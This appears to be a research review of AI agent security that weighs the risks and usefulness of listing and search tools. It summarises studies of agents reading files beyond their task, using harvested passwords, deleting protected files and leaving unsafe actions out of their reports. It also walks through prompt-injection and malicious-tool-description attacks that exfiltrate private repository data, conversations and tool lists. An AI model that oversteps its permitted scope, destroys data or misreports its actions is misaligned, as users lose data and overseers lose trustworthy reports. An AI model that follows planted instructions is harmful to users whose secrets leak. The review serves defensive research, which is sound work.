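| Planted text reaches the model | The agent works through a list of issues | An automatic process passes on one issue |
| The agent learns what to take | It finds the user's other repositories | The issue names the repository |
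| The agent reads the material | Private repositories | A file in a private repository |
| The data leaves | Public pull request | Public comment |

Removing every listing and search tool would probably have stopped the 2025 demonstration but not GitLost. However, Noma's researchers knew the private repository's name because they controlled the test, and an outsider would have to learn or guess it. In the 2025 demonstration, the attacker didn't need to know a name because the agent found it, which is the difference we would expect from the first premise.

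Several developers objected that Noma had itself caused the GitLost leak by giving the agent a token that covered private repositories, against GitHub's advice. The writer at mcp.directory accepts the point about the token but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. It would be more useful to know how many organisations have given similar access to an agent that answers strangers, but the writer can only guess.

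### Instructions in tool descriptions

The publishers of MCP servers write the tool descriptions in an agent's prompt and can plant instructions in them. An agent can therefore read planted instructions before it opens any document. Listing the tools is enough to deliver the instructions to the model, even if the agent never calls the tool whose description contains them.

*ToolTweak* (2025) credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with showing that one tool's description can change how an agent uses its other tools. An attacker could use this to read secrets and private messages. Reviewing a description once may not be enough, because a publisher can change it after the user approves the tool.

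An agent with a large catalogue of tools may have to search for tools as well as documents. Software first compares the task with all the tool descriptions and draws up a shortlist, then the model chooses from it. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use a misleading description to get a tool shortlisted and then chosen.

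The assumed attacker can publish a tool in an open catalogue and knows roughly what kind of task to target, such as checking the weather. The attacker doesn't know how users will phrase their requests, which other tools the catalogue contains or which model the agent uses, and can't test the attack on the real system beforehand.

In one of the two test collections, the malicious tool always made the shortlist. GPT-4o chose it in 96.43% of attempts, although the researchers had developed the tool's description on a different model. The defences they tried were insufficient. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may choose more carefully. But separate software draws up the shortlist, so a better model would not necessarily keep the malicious tool off it.

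*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what an attacker could steal through a malicious tool once an agent had chosen it. A tool normally receives only what the agent passes to it, so the attacker writes a name and description that lead the agent to pass along the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of other tools. The user must already have installed the tool. The attacker knows which agent product the user has and can experiment on a copy of it, but doesn't know the user's data, other tools or choice of model.

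Jia and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated users. The agent chose the malicious tool for 86% to 92% of them, depending on which information the attacker wanted. With six other models, including GPT-5.1, the range was 56% to 85%. In the tests aimed at the tool list, when those models chose the malicious tool, they passed on an average of 73% to 92% of the tool names. An attacker could use those names to work out which services a user had connected.

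The attack needed no discovery tool because the agent had loaded the tool list into its prompt at the start. So even if a company stops its agent from telling strangers which tools it has, the agent may still reveal them to a tool's publisher.

Neither study measured how often people install malicious tools. The simulated users in ContextLeak also had only three to five other tools each, so the agent had few alternatives to the malicious one. An organisation that installs only tools it has reviewed, and checks for changes to their descriptions, would avoid most of this risk, but its agents could no longer pick up a new tool whenever a task needed one.

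### Planning before reading

When an agent decides each step after reading the last result, planted text has many chances to change what the agent does. The agent could instead write a plan first, while the prompt still contains only the user's request and the developer's material.

In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and personal notes. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests to plant in the material the agents read. For each model and approach, they ran 500 cases, pairing every ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones.

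| Model | Attack success rate, deciding step by step | Attack success rate, planning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Average | 90.55% | 79.05% |

When the models planned first, about 13% fewer attacks succeeded on average, and 21% fewer for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Planning did not help DeepSeek-v3, where the two-point rise in successful attacks is small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following complicated instructions, which makes them easier to manipulate but also helps them keep to a plan. Four models are too few to establish this.

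Zhang and colleagues' attack success rates are far higher than the 4.7% that Hofer and colleagues measured for GPT-5 with their best attack method. Zhang and colleagues gave a plausible reason for each malicious request, and the two studies used different tools and tasks. Because the results differ so much, neither study's rates are a good guide to how often an attack would succeed elsewhere. The comparison between step-by-step decisions and planning is more useful because the models, tools and sets of requests were the same.

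Zhang and colleagues did not report how many ordinary requests the agents completed, so nobody can apply the test of proportion to their result. They do warn that planning may make an agent less able to handle unexpected situations.

Planning had a modest effect partly because the plan was only guidance, and the agent could still depart from it after reading planted text. In a stricter design, the surrounding software would refuse any call that was not in the plan. For the 2025 GitHub request, the plan would be to list the issues in the public repository, read them and report to the user. Planted text could still distort the report, but it could not add a search for other repositories or a pull request. This would break the attack chain after the planted text reached the model, without removing the agent's listing tool.

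The protection depends on how much the plan leaves open. If one step is to search for whatever customer a message mentions, whoever wrote the message chooses the customer. A plan that allows the agent to search any repository and post anything it finds would give little protection.

A strict plan also prevents tasks in which the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. In the supplier-contract example, the agent listed the supplier's folder only after a search found a draft there. A careful planner could have allowed for that with a step to list the folder of any likely match. A bug repair would be much harder to plan, because each file the agent opens may point to another that nobody had thought relevant.

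Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in the material it reads. If a user asks an agent to read a colleague's email and carry out the requests in it, the agent can't complete its plan until it has read the email. The software could let the agent write a new plan at that point, but the prompt would then contain the email, along with any instructions an attacker had planted in it.

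## Agents that look further than the task needs

An agent can go through private files without any attacker telling it to. Usually it is trying to finish its task, and it searches more widely because something it expected to find is missing or the request is vague.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article from November, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and which often include passwords. Some of the passwords were live, and the assistant exposed them. The article's tags include NordLayer, which sells security products to businesses, and its product AI Scout. The story therefore probably comes from a company that benefits from worry about AI agents, and it isn't reliable evidence of how common such cases are.

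It is still a useful illustration because the assistant was looking for one file and took in every setting on the machine. The usual command for listing environment variables prints each name with its value, so an agent often finds and reads them in one step. A password read this way enters the prompt. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the password has then left the computer, even if the agent never mentions it. The password also stays in the prompt, so planted text that the agent reads later could get the agent to send it out without another search.

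### What agents do when something is missing

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) measured how agents react to ordinary errors. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file in two sentences, on isolated test computers with obstacles they had set up. No text in the tests came from an attacker. Four of the seven obstacles were on the computer: a missing file, a missing software component, and two kinds of file that the agent's account could not normally open. The other three were on the web: a page that did not exist, a page that loaded only in part, and a site that refused further requests.

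Most of the runs used GPT-5 in four agent products: Codex, Claw Code, Magentic-One and the HAL Generalist Agent. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. They ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Of 2,000 runs with an obstacle, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The 406 successful runs without an obstacle included only one such behaviour. A language model graded the runs using rules that human experts had revised. In a check of 260 behaviours, its labels agreed with the experts' 96.5% of the time.

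The rate varied with the obstacle. It was 92% when a site refused further requests and 81% when a file was missing, but only 11% when a software component was missing. That may be because the error message for a missing component normally names it, so the agent has little to look for. The 65% average depends on the mix of obstacles the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

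### Looking and opening

Jha and colleagues sort unsafe behaviour into 13 categories, two of which cover exploring the user's computer. Local reconnaissance means probing the computer, for example by listing folders, searching files for a keyword or checking permissions. The agent does this unprompted, unlike the reconnaissance in earlier sections, which served an intruder. Out-of-scope local access means reading material the task did not call for, such as logs or neighbouring files. An agent that lists file names is doing reconnaissance, and it moves into the second category when it opens a file.

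The difference shows most clearly in the missing-file test. These are the GPT-5 runs in which each behaviour reached medium or high severity:

| Agent product | Runs | Local reconnaissance | Out-of-scope reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| Codex | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Magentic-One | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 23 (32%) | 53 (74%) |

In the table, agents read unrelated files more than twice as often as they went looking for them. The grading rules probably explain the difference, because they count narrow probing related to the task as low severity, and the table leaves those cases out. Many agents presumably listed files in a way no one would object to, then opened unrelated ones they found.

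When the file existed but required higher privileges, the agent did reconnaissance in 26 of 72 runs and read outside the task's scope in 27. In 44 runs, it at least explored using higher privileges, which is more a problem of access than of discovery.

Tight permissions would not have prevented one incident, because the agent read only public files. In a trial run, an agent using GPT-5.2 tried to open a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website. It then found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

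Users often can't tell that any of this has happened, because agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports. Reconnaissance and out-of-scope reading both became more common in more capable models, from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce unsafe behaviour overall. Opus 4.8 behaved unsafely in 53 of its 80 runs, although it was much less likely than the other models to misreport what it had done. Half of the 80 runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, which led to reconnaissance that rarely or never appeared without it.

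The missing-file test measures the harm from looking around but includes no cases in which looking around would have helped. The file was nowhere on the computer, so looking around could not succeed and the right response was to tell the user. In everyday work, the user has often misspelt the name or moved the file to a nearby folder, and a quick listing solves the problem.

A crude remedy is to limit how many steps an agent may take. By the researchers' preliminary calculation, stopping every run after ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 11% of the successful runs that had no obstacles. Stopping after three would have prevented 70% and cut short 50%. A step limit restricts all of an agent's work, though, so these figures are of little use for estimating how many successful runs a limit on exploring alone would cut short.

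### Requests that leave the limits unsaid

Vague requests cause similar trouble even when nothing is broken. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to a project, and one held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

The researchers built 500 such tasks, each with a safe way to finish. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read something sensitive. In simplified notation, an action a is overeager when

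a ∉ A and (W ≠ ∅ or R ∩ S ≠ ∅)

Here A is the set of authorised actions, W is what the action changed, R is what it read, and S is a list of sensitive places drawn up in advance, such as stored login keys and the user's command history. Under this definition, listing a folder counts as overeager only if the folder is on the sensitive list. Opening an unrelated but ordinary file does not count, though Jha and colleagues might well have counted it.

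Some of the tasks test whether agents go looking for secrets. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a service to a test environment. Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, searched the user's past commands for a database password, copied it into a settings file and completed the deployment. Nobody had said the agent could use that password, though the user might have been pleased with the result.

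Qu and colleagues found that stating the permitted scope in the prompt can make such a test unreliable, because the agent can compare its actions with the text instead of working out the limits itself. They gave Claude Code 76 tasks with and without a paragraph stating the scope. Removing the paragraph raised the share of overeager runs from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 as the model, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

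The effect was much smaller in the 500 main tasks, which also varied the wording, the files and other features. With GLM-4.6, the rate was 11.8% with explicit limits on scope in the prompt and 14.4% with no hint of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Stating the limits may therefore help users as well as distort tests, but how much it helps is uncertain.

The main results varied more with the agent product than with the model:

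| Agent product | Overeager runs, Sonnet 4.6 | Overeager runs, MiniMax-M2.7 | Overeager runs, GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, overreached least and completed the most tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute its restraint to asking before it continues, but this is doubtful because they had switched off confirmation prompts in OpenHands and the other products. The measured rates of overreach may also be somewhat too high. In a sample of 50 runs, fixed rules flagged 25 as overeager, and human reviewers agreed with 19 of those.

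### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can overreach even when the task doesn't require a search. Suppose a user asks about an appointment, and the agent has one tool that reads the calendar and another that searches the whole workspace, including email and files. Either tool can answer the question, but the workspace search may put a lot of private material into the prompt.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested choices of this kind with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three modest and three more powerful, and any of them could do the job. The agent saw all six descriptions from the start. A modest tool could return a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a failure whenever the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones.

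Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the 99 tasks where the powerful tools exposed more data than necessary, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Errors again increased the use of powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five tasks, after trying one modest tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two modest tools in 35 tasks.

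Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of unnecessarily powerful tools. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of them from 64.9% to 27.0% with little change in its scores on general tests.

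A cheaper idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this on the same 544 tasks with eight models. They labelled each tool as read, write or administer and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tested a general instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which the labels had the largest effect, were:

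| What the agent received | Powerful tool before trying every modest one | Powerful tool at any point | Completed with modest tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the rate that ToolPrivBench measures, but mostly by delaying the agent's use of the powerful tool. The agent tried all three modest tools, got an error from each, and then used the powerful one, although retrying any of the modest tools would have worked. Combining the labels with the instruction did much more to keep the agent from using a powerful tool at all. When the researchers replaced the labels with irrelevant response times, no model improved significantly, so the effect came from the information about privilege, not just the extra text.

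In the experiment, the labels separated modest from powerful tools perfectly. Parkinson and colleagues warn that real labels would need a trustworthy source, since anyone who can alter a tool's description could also alter its label. The labels kept most of their effect on two small models when the researchers replaced 30% of the numbers in them with random ones, but a publisher who wants an agent to choose a particular tool would pick the numbers deliberately.

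Without any labels or instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, which kept users' data safer, but it completed only 19.9% of all tasks. It typically tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, leaving the user without an answer.

### Discovery or poor judgement

ToolPrivBench is good evidence that much of this overreach is poor judgement about scope, because agents chose badly even though they had already been given every option. The comparison of agent products also supports this. All four products gave the agent a shell, which can list and search files, so the ability to discover things can't explain why the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% with the same model.

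Discovery has more effect on what a lapse of judgement exposes. In the missing-file test, an agent that could open only the file named by the user would have received an error and had nothing else to open. Most of the 53 cases of out-of-scope reading presumably depended on the agent finding the other files first. Discovery therefore increases what a well-meaning agent can find by accident, as well as what an intruder can reach (premise 1 of the argument). But the researchers did not run the test without listing and search, so the size of the effect is unknown.

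The evidence conflicts on whether better models are less likely to look further than the task needs. In ToolPrivBench, two small open models did worst, but Jha and colleagues found more out-of-scope reading as OpenAI's models improved. One possible explanation is that better models are more careful when choosing from a fixed set of options, but also think of more places to look when they are stuck.

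The case for restricting an agent is also different when there is no attacker. Attacks may affect one task in a thousand, whereas missing files and failed connections are routine. But the harm from each routine failure is usually smaller, because no attacker is trying to collect what the agent reads. Software that blocks access to files a task doesn't need would reduce the harm without relying on the agent's judgement, if someone can specify which files the task needs.

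### Looking before deleting

Looking around can also prevent harm. In another clean-up task from Qu and colleagues, OpenHands, running GLM-4.6, mistook a folder of old material for temporary leftovers and deleted it. The folder contained a database file that the organisation had to keep for compliance, and a note marked "do not delete". An agent that had listed the folder and opened the note would have had a clear reason to stop. OpenHands also mistakenly deleted a folder of old scripts, and the researchers recorded that it did so "without investigating".

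The researchers who designed this task wrote out how a cautious agent would behave, starting with listing the folder. An agent that couldn't list the folder would have to delete files blindly, refuse the job, or ask the user about each file.

How closely the agent needs to look depends on the file. It can identify most temporary files by name, but it had to open the note. To confirm that the old password file in the first clean-up task held live passwords, the agent would have had to read them into its prompt, as the coding assistant did with the environment variables. It could instead have left the file alone and asked the user, as Qu and colleagues expect a cautious agent to do.

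The paper does not report whether the agents that looked first did less damage. Its logs record both listings and deletions, so it should be possible to find out.

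## What agents lose when listing and search are removed

Premise 3 is that discovery tools add more risk than their usefulness justifies, so testing it requires measuring that usefulness. Researchers usually do this by ablation, which means removing a tool and running the same tasks again. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, and few experiments remove only the discovery tools.

### How to run a fair test

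*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an ablation as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else fixed, including the model, prompt, tasks, token budget and scoring. If the prompt also gets shorter when the tool is removed, nobody can tell which change affected the score.

An agent may also ignore a tool it has, or get the same result without it. Jarmak therefore recommends logging, for each task, whether the agent with the tool used it and whether the agent without it had another way to get the same result. One task in Jarmak's own benchmark seemed ideal, but the agent worked on it for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak left the task out of the comparison because the agents with and without the tool had in effect done the same thing. Researchers need to set a rule for leaving out tasks before they see the scores, since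 otherwise they could drop tasks that weaken their result.

A search tool may look better on a small, curated collection than on a large one full of near matches, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

Small differences in results mean little without repeated runs. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent several times on 135 database questions. Its success rate varied by no more than 2.2 percentage points, but between any two runs, about a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

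### Why a shell spoils the test

An agent that keeps a command shell can still list and search after losing its separate tools for doing so.

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) measured how this affects the results. They ran Claude Code and Codex with their normal tools, with a shell and read-only browsing tools, and with a single tool that runs Python code and shell commands. The agents worked on 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, and 100 code changes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub problem reports. They attempted each task three times in each set-up. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two set-ups.

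| Tasks | Agent | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | none | −24.6% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (could be chance) |
| Code changes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (could be chance) |
| Code changes | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

The restriction did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. It clearly reduced costs in two of the four cases and may have raised them in one.

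Codex's saving on code changes came partly from how it searched. One script could do several lookups at once and trim the results before they reached the model. The 99th-percentile result length fell from about 40,000 characters to 17,000. In one example, a broad keyword search with the normal tools filled the prompt with unrelated test data, while a narrower search by script returned 1,514 characters.

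Claude Code's extra cost came more from editing, because it had to write a script for every change to a file. Much of the extra cost also came from tasks the agent failed. On tasks that every set-up usually solved, it shrank to 4.1%.

Every coding agent in the experiment could search, so the success rates show only that the agents don't need a separate tool for it, not that they can do without search. An organisation that removes the listing tool from an agent with a shell should therefore expect to lose little usefulness and gain little security.

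Separate tools seem to have mattered more when models were weaker. In 2024 the SWE-agent paper reported that purpose-built tools raised the success rate of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, on SWE-bench by 10.7 percentage points compared with a plain shell. The comparison changed all the tools at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from search. A later version of the agent, about 100 lines long and with only a shell, solved more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the benchmark.

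Large tool catalogues raise a similar question, because an agent can load every tool description at the start or reach the tools some other way. Anthropic and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, have reported cutting token use by about 98–99% by having agents write code that calls outside services instead of calling each tool directly. These reports include no benchmark, as Yang, Yu and Desell point out, so they don't show how many tasks the agents still completed.

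### A reading tool that also lists

In *CODESTRUCT*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) removed a tool that is harder for a shell to replace. CODESTRUCT gives a coding agent one tool for reading code and another for editing it. Both tools work with named parts of a program, such as functions, instead of lines of text. The researchers tested two models with and without each tool on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

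| Set-up | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text tools | 14.8% | 60.4% |
| Both CODESTRUCT tools | 16.0% | 62.0% |
| Without the editing tool | 12.8% | 60.6% |
| Without the reading tool | 8.2% | 56.8% |

Removing the reading tool lowered the success rate by 7.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 5.2 for GPT-5-mini. The test of proportion measures the loss as a share of completed tasks, which was 49% for Qwen3-32B and 8% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-32B also had to process about 40% more text, and GPT-5-mini 8% more.

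Only part of this loss comes from discovery, because the reading tool does three jobs. It lists the files in a folder, outlines the functions and classes in a large file, and returns the code of a function when given its name. The first two jobs are discovery, and the third is access. The experiment removed all three together, so the loss of discovery alone could account for anywhere from very little of the total to most of it.

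The agents without the reading tool also did worse than agents with ordinary text tools, which have no structured reading either. Kim and colleagues explain that the agent's prompts and planning still relied on the missing tool. The experiment held everything else fixed, so the instructions were not updated, but a company that removed a tool permanently would presumably rewrite them and might lose much less performance. With both CODESTRUCT tools, the agents beat those with ordinary tools by only 1.2 and 1.6 points.

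Without the reading tool, Qwen3-32B failed 60 tasks it had solved with the tool. On those tasks it used the shell almost twice as often and tried nearly eight times as many text replacements. It ran out of room in its prompt in 45 of the 60, compared with nine when it had the tool. GPT-5-mini rarely ran out of room. It failed 54 tasks it had solved with the tool, but its net loss was 26, so it must also have solved 28 that it had failed with the tool.

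On one task, an agent with both tools needed 37 steps. Without the reading tool, it needed 145 steps, mostly to read whole files and search for text, but still produced a working fix. Removing a discovery tool can therefore make an agent slower and more expensive without lowering its success rate.

Removing listing and search may also make the agent less safe. An agent that can't search for a function may read several whole files to find it, bringing more private material into its prompt.

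### Taking away only the names

Khoeurn and colleagues came closer to isolating discovery. Their agent answers questions by querying a database. It works from a vocabulary of business terms and doesn't start with the real table and column names. One of its tools translates requests in those terms into database queries. The agent sees the real names only through this tool, because its instructions forbid it to query the database's own catalogue.

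Removing the translator therefore takes away both a translation service and a source of names. To separate the two, Khoeurn and colleagues tested a substitute that gives the real name for each business term the agent asks about and does no translating. If F is the success rate of the full agent, S the rate with the substitute and N the rate with neither, then

F − N = (F − S) + (S − N)

The first bracket measures what the translator's own work contributes, and the second measures what the names contribute. The researchers also made copies of the databases in which meaningless codes replaced the real names. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 135 questions that used SQLite, a common type of database:

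| What the agent had | Guessable names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Real names, one term at a time | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| List of every column in the tables it asked about | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| None of these | 76.8% | 22.2% |

With guessable names, removing the translator lowered performance by only 3.2 points, which could be chance. The formula splits this drop into −8.4 points for translating and +11.6 for seeing the names. Translating made the agent worse, which hid most of the value of seeing the names. With meaningless names, removing the translator lowered performance by 56.8 points, made up of −8.4 for translating and +65.2 for seeing the names.

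The second bracket measures discovery better because neither agent in that comparison has the translator. When the names were withheld, Gemini answered 13% fewer questions if it could guess them and 75% fewer if it couldn't. With meaningless names, the two smaller models in the study answered 65% and 76% fewer.

In the thousand-document thought experiment, the random names that would stop an intruder without a listing also hinder a legitimate agent the most. An organisation that relies on random names and a missing listing to keep intruders out therefore needs to give its agent another source of names.

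Even the 22.2% overstates what the agent could do without the names, because some descriptions in the business vocabulary included sample queries with the new codes, and the agent copied them. On the 24 questions where the vocabulary revealed no new names, all three models failed every time.

How well an agent guesses also depends on the model. Another 197 questions used BigQuery, Google's cloud database, where the agent also had to work out which project and dataset held each table. Without the names, Gemini's success rate fell from 83.1% to 58.2%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 57.9% to 9.6%.

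Supplying names one at a time worked at least as well for Gemini as listing every column in a table, and significantly better on BigQuery. On SQLite, it also showed the agent fewer columns, about 20 per question compared with 28. The smallest model did somewhat better with the full list, perhaps because it was worse at choosing what to request.

The experiment did not remove discovery completely, since every version of the agent could still list the business terms. An agent that didn't know what subjects the database covered would presumably have done worse.

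### Tasks that consist of finding

In those database questions, the user at least described the answer they wanted. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a description, giving each one a whole code repository and asking it to find and fix as many bugs as it could. The benchmark has 4,068 bugs from 100 repositories, and the projects' own developers later fixed every bug.

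The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them. To find out why the score was so low, the researchers gave two models progressively more information on 20 of the repositories:

| Information supplied | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Bug reports and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |

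Lieret and colleagues conclude that finding the bugs is much harder than fixing them. But finding a bug involves both getting to the right lines and recognising that something is wrong with them. Sol fixed only 19.2% of the bugs when it had the exact lines, compared with 75.3% when it had a description of each problem and had to find the lines itself.

Adding the line ranges to the description raised Sol's score by only 2.8 points. A strong agent with a clear description and a shell can usually find the right place in the code. Search is most useful in this situation, when the agent knows what to look for but not where it is. Luna gained 7.0 points from the line ranges, so a weaker agent may depend more on being told where the problem is.

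Some of the difficulty came from handling many bugs at once. When Sol had the line ranges and a separate run for each bug, it fixed 39.2% of the bugs, twice as many as when it handled them all in one run.

The agents often read the right files but did not fix them. After 140 actions, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed a change, edited 6.2%, and fixed every known bug in 1.7%. A better search tool would not have helped Sol fix the files it had already read.

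Lieret and colleagues added information but did not remove any tools, so their experiment does not show what an agent would lose without listing and search. An agent given no file names and no way to find any could hardly begin, so it would lose nearly everything it can currently do on such tasks. For Sol, that loss would be at most 4.8 points. The loss may grow as models improve, and OpenAI has already released newer models than those tested.

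File-by-file permissions would also be hard to write for this kind of work. A person or another program might use a bug report to predict which part of the repository the agent will need. Without a report, any file could contain a bug, so the narrowest permission that fits the task covers the whole repository.

### Better search and better results

Removing listing and search completely is an extreme measure, and an organisation might accept a weaker search tool instead. Jarmak's comparison of agents on 370 tasks in large code collections gives some idea of how much that could matter. One group of agents had the code on the same computer and used ordinary file tools, while the other reached it through a dedicated search server.

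With the server, search results included at least one needed file in 56% of tasks, up from 33%. The average score for the finished work rose by only 0.035 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.058). Jarmak notes that the interval is probably too narrow, because many tasks came from the same repositories. Much of the extra material that the agents found did not lead to correct work.

Both groups could still find files, so the result doesn't show what happens when search is removed. But it suggests that once an agent has some way to search, a moderate change in search quality may have a much smaller effect on its work.

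### Office documents and large collections

There is less evidence about office work, and it tends to measure finding documents and reading them together. *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) contains 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, totaling 89,000 pages. Leading models from early 2026 answered fewer than 5% correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Agents given the whole collection averaged 34.1%.

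Without the collection, the agents would therefore lose at least 85% of their correct answers. That figure measures the effect of having the documents at all, and an agent that could open each bulletin by its date might need little searching. The collection was also hard to read because it contained scanned pages and complicated tables. Converting it into a cleaner format improved the agents' scores by an average of 16.1%, so some of the remaining failures came from the format rather than from search.

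Searching gets harder as a collection grows. *MExAS* (2026) tests whether agents can find all the documents of a given kind. On all ten of its tasks, agents built on Codex found a smaller share of the right documents as the collection grew from 100 documents to about 10,000. The researchers also tried having a cheaper model read every document instead of searching, and expected this to work about equally well at any size. This method suits requests for everything of a certain kind, but a model then reads every private file in the collection, including those a good search would have excluded.

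Agents can also do better with an organised overview than by searching the raw files. In *Follow the Entities* (2026), agents with a map of the collection gave better answers at a lower average cost. Four other ways of organising the collection did not consistently help.

The supplier-contract request falls between these cases. The user could describe the contract, and an agent could probably have found it with one good search. None of these studies reports how often such a request would fail if the agent could open files but not search for them.

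### Losses by kind of task

The table gives the closest measurement for each kind of task. The percentages come from different tests and models, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

| Kind of task | Closest test | Success with discovery | Success without | Share of completed tasks lost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target named in advance | Database questions with guessable names (Khoeurn and colleagues, Gemini) | 88.4% | 76.8% | 13% | A test that supplies the exact names, where the loss should be close to zero |
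| Target describable | Database questions with meaningless names (Khoeurn and colleagues, Gemini) | 87.4% | 22.2% | 75% | A test that also removes the list of business terms |
| Target describable | Bug repair without the reading tool (Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B) | 62.0% and 16.0% | 56.8% and 8.2% | 8% and 49% | A test without a shell that removes only listing and search |
| Target describable | Questions about Treasury bulletins (*OfficeQA Pro*) | 34.1% | Under 5% | At least 85% | A test that removes search but lets the agent open documents by name |
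| Target unknown | Finding and fixing unreported bugs (Lieret and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 4.8% | Not measured | Not measured, probably almost all | Any test that removes listing and search |

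## Limiting discovery without removing it

An agent without listing and search tools may be unable to do most of its work, especially when it can't guess the names it needs. Product makers and researchers have therefore mostly tried to narrow discovery. Some hide part of a company's files from search, some hide tools from the agent, and others let the agent request anything but refuse particular requests.

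All of these designs require a person or program to judge what the agent will need before the agent has found it, which is the problem the supplier contract posed for least privilege.

### Hiding sites from search

Microsoft offers two controls for SharePoint that change what people and agents can find without changing what they are allowed to open. Switching one on is roughly like taking the listing tool away from one of the two agents in the thought experiment, who both had the same 1,000 documents.

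The blunter control is an allowed list. According to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*, an administrator picks up to 100 sites, which are shared spaces for teams or projects. Company-wide search and Copilot then cover only those sites and material the user already has some connection with. This material includes the user's own files, email, chats and calendar, files from sites they often visit, and files they have worked on or colleagues have shared with them directly. The list can cover more than 100 sites, because a hub site counts as one however many other sites belong to it.

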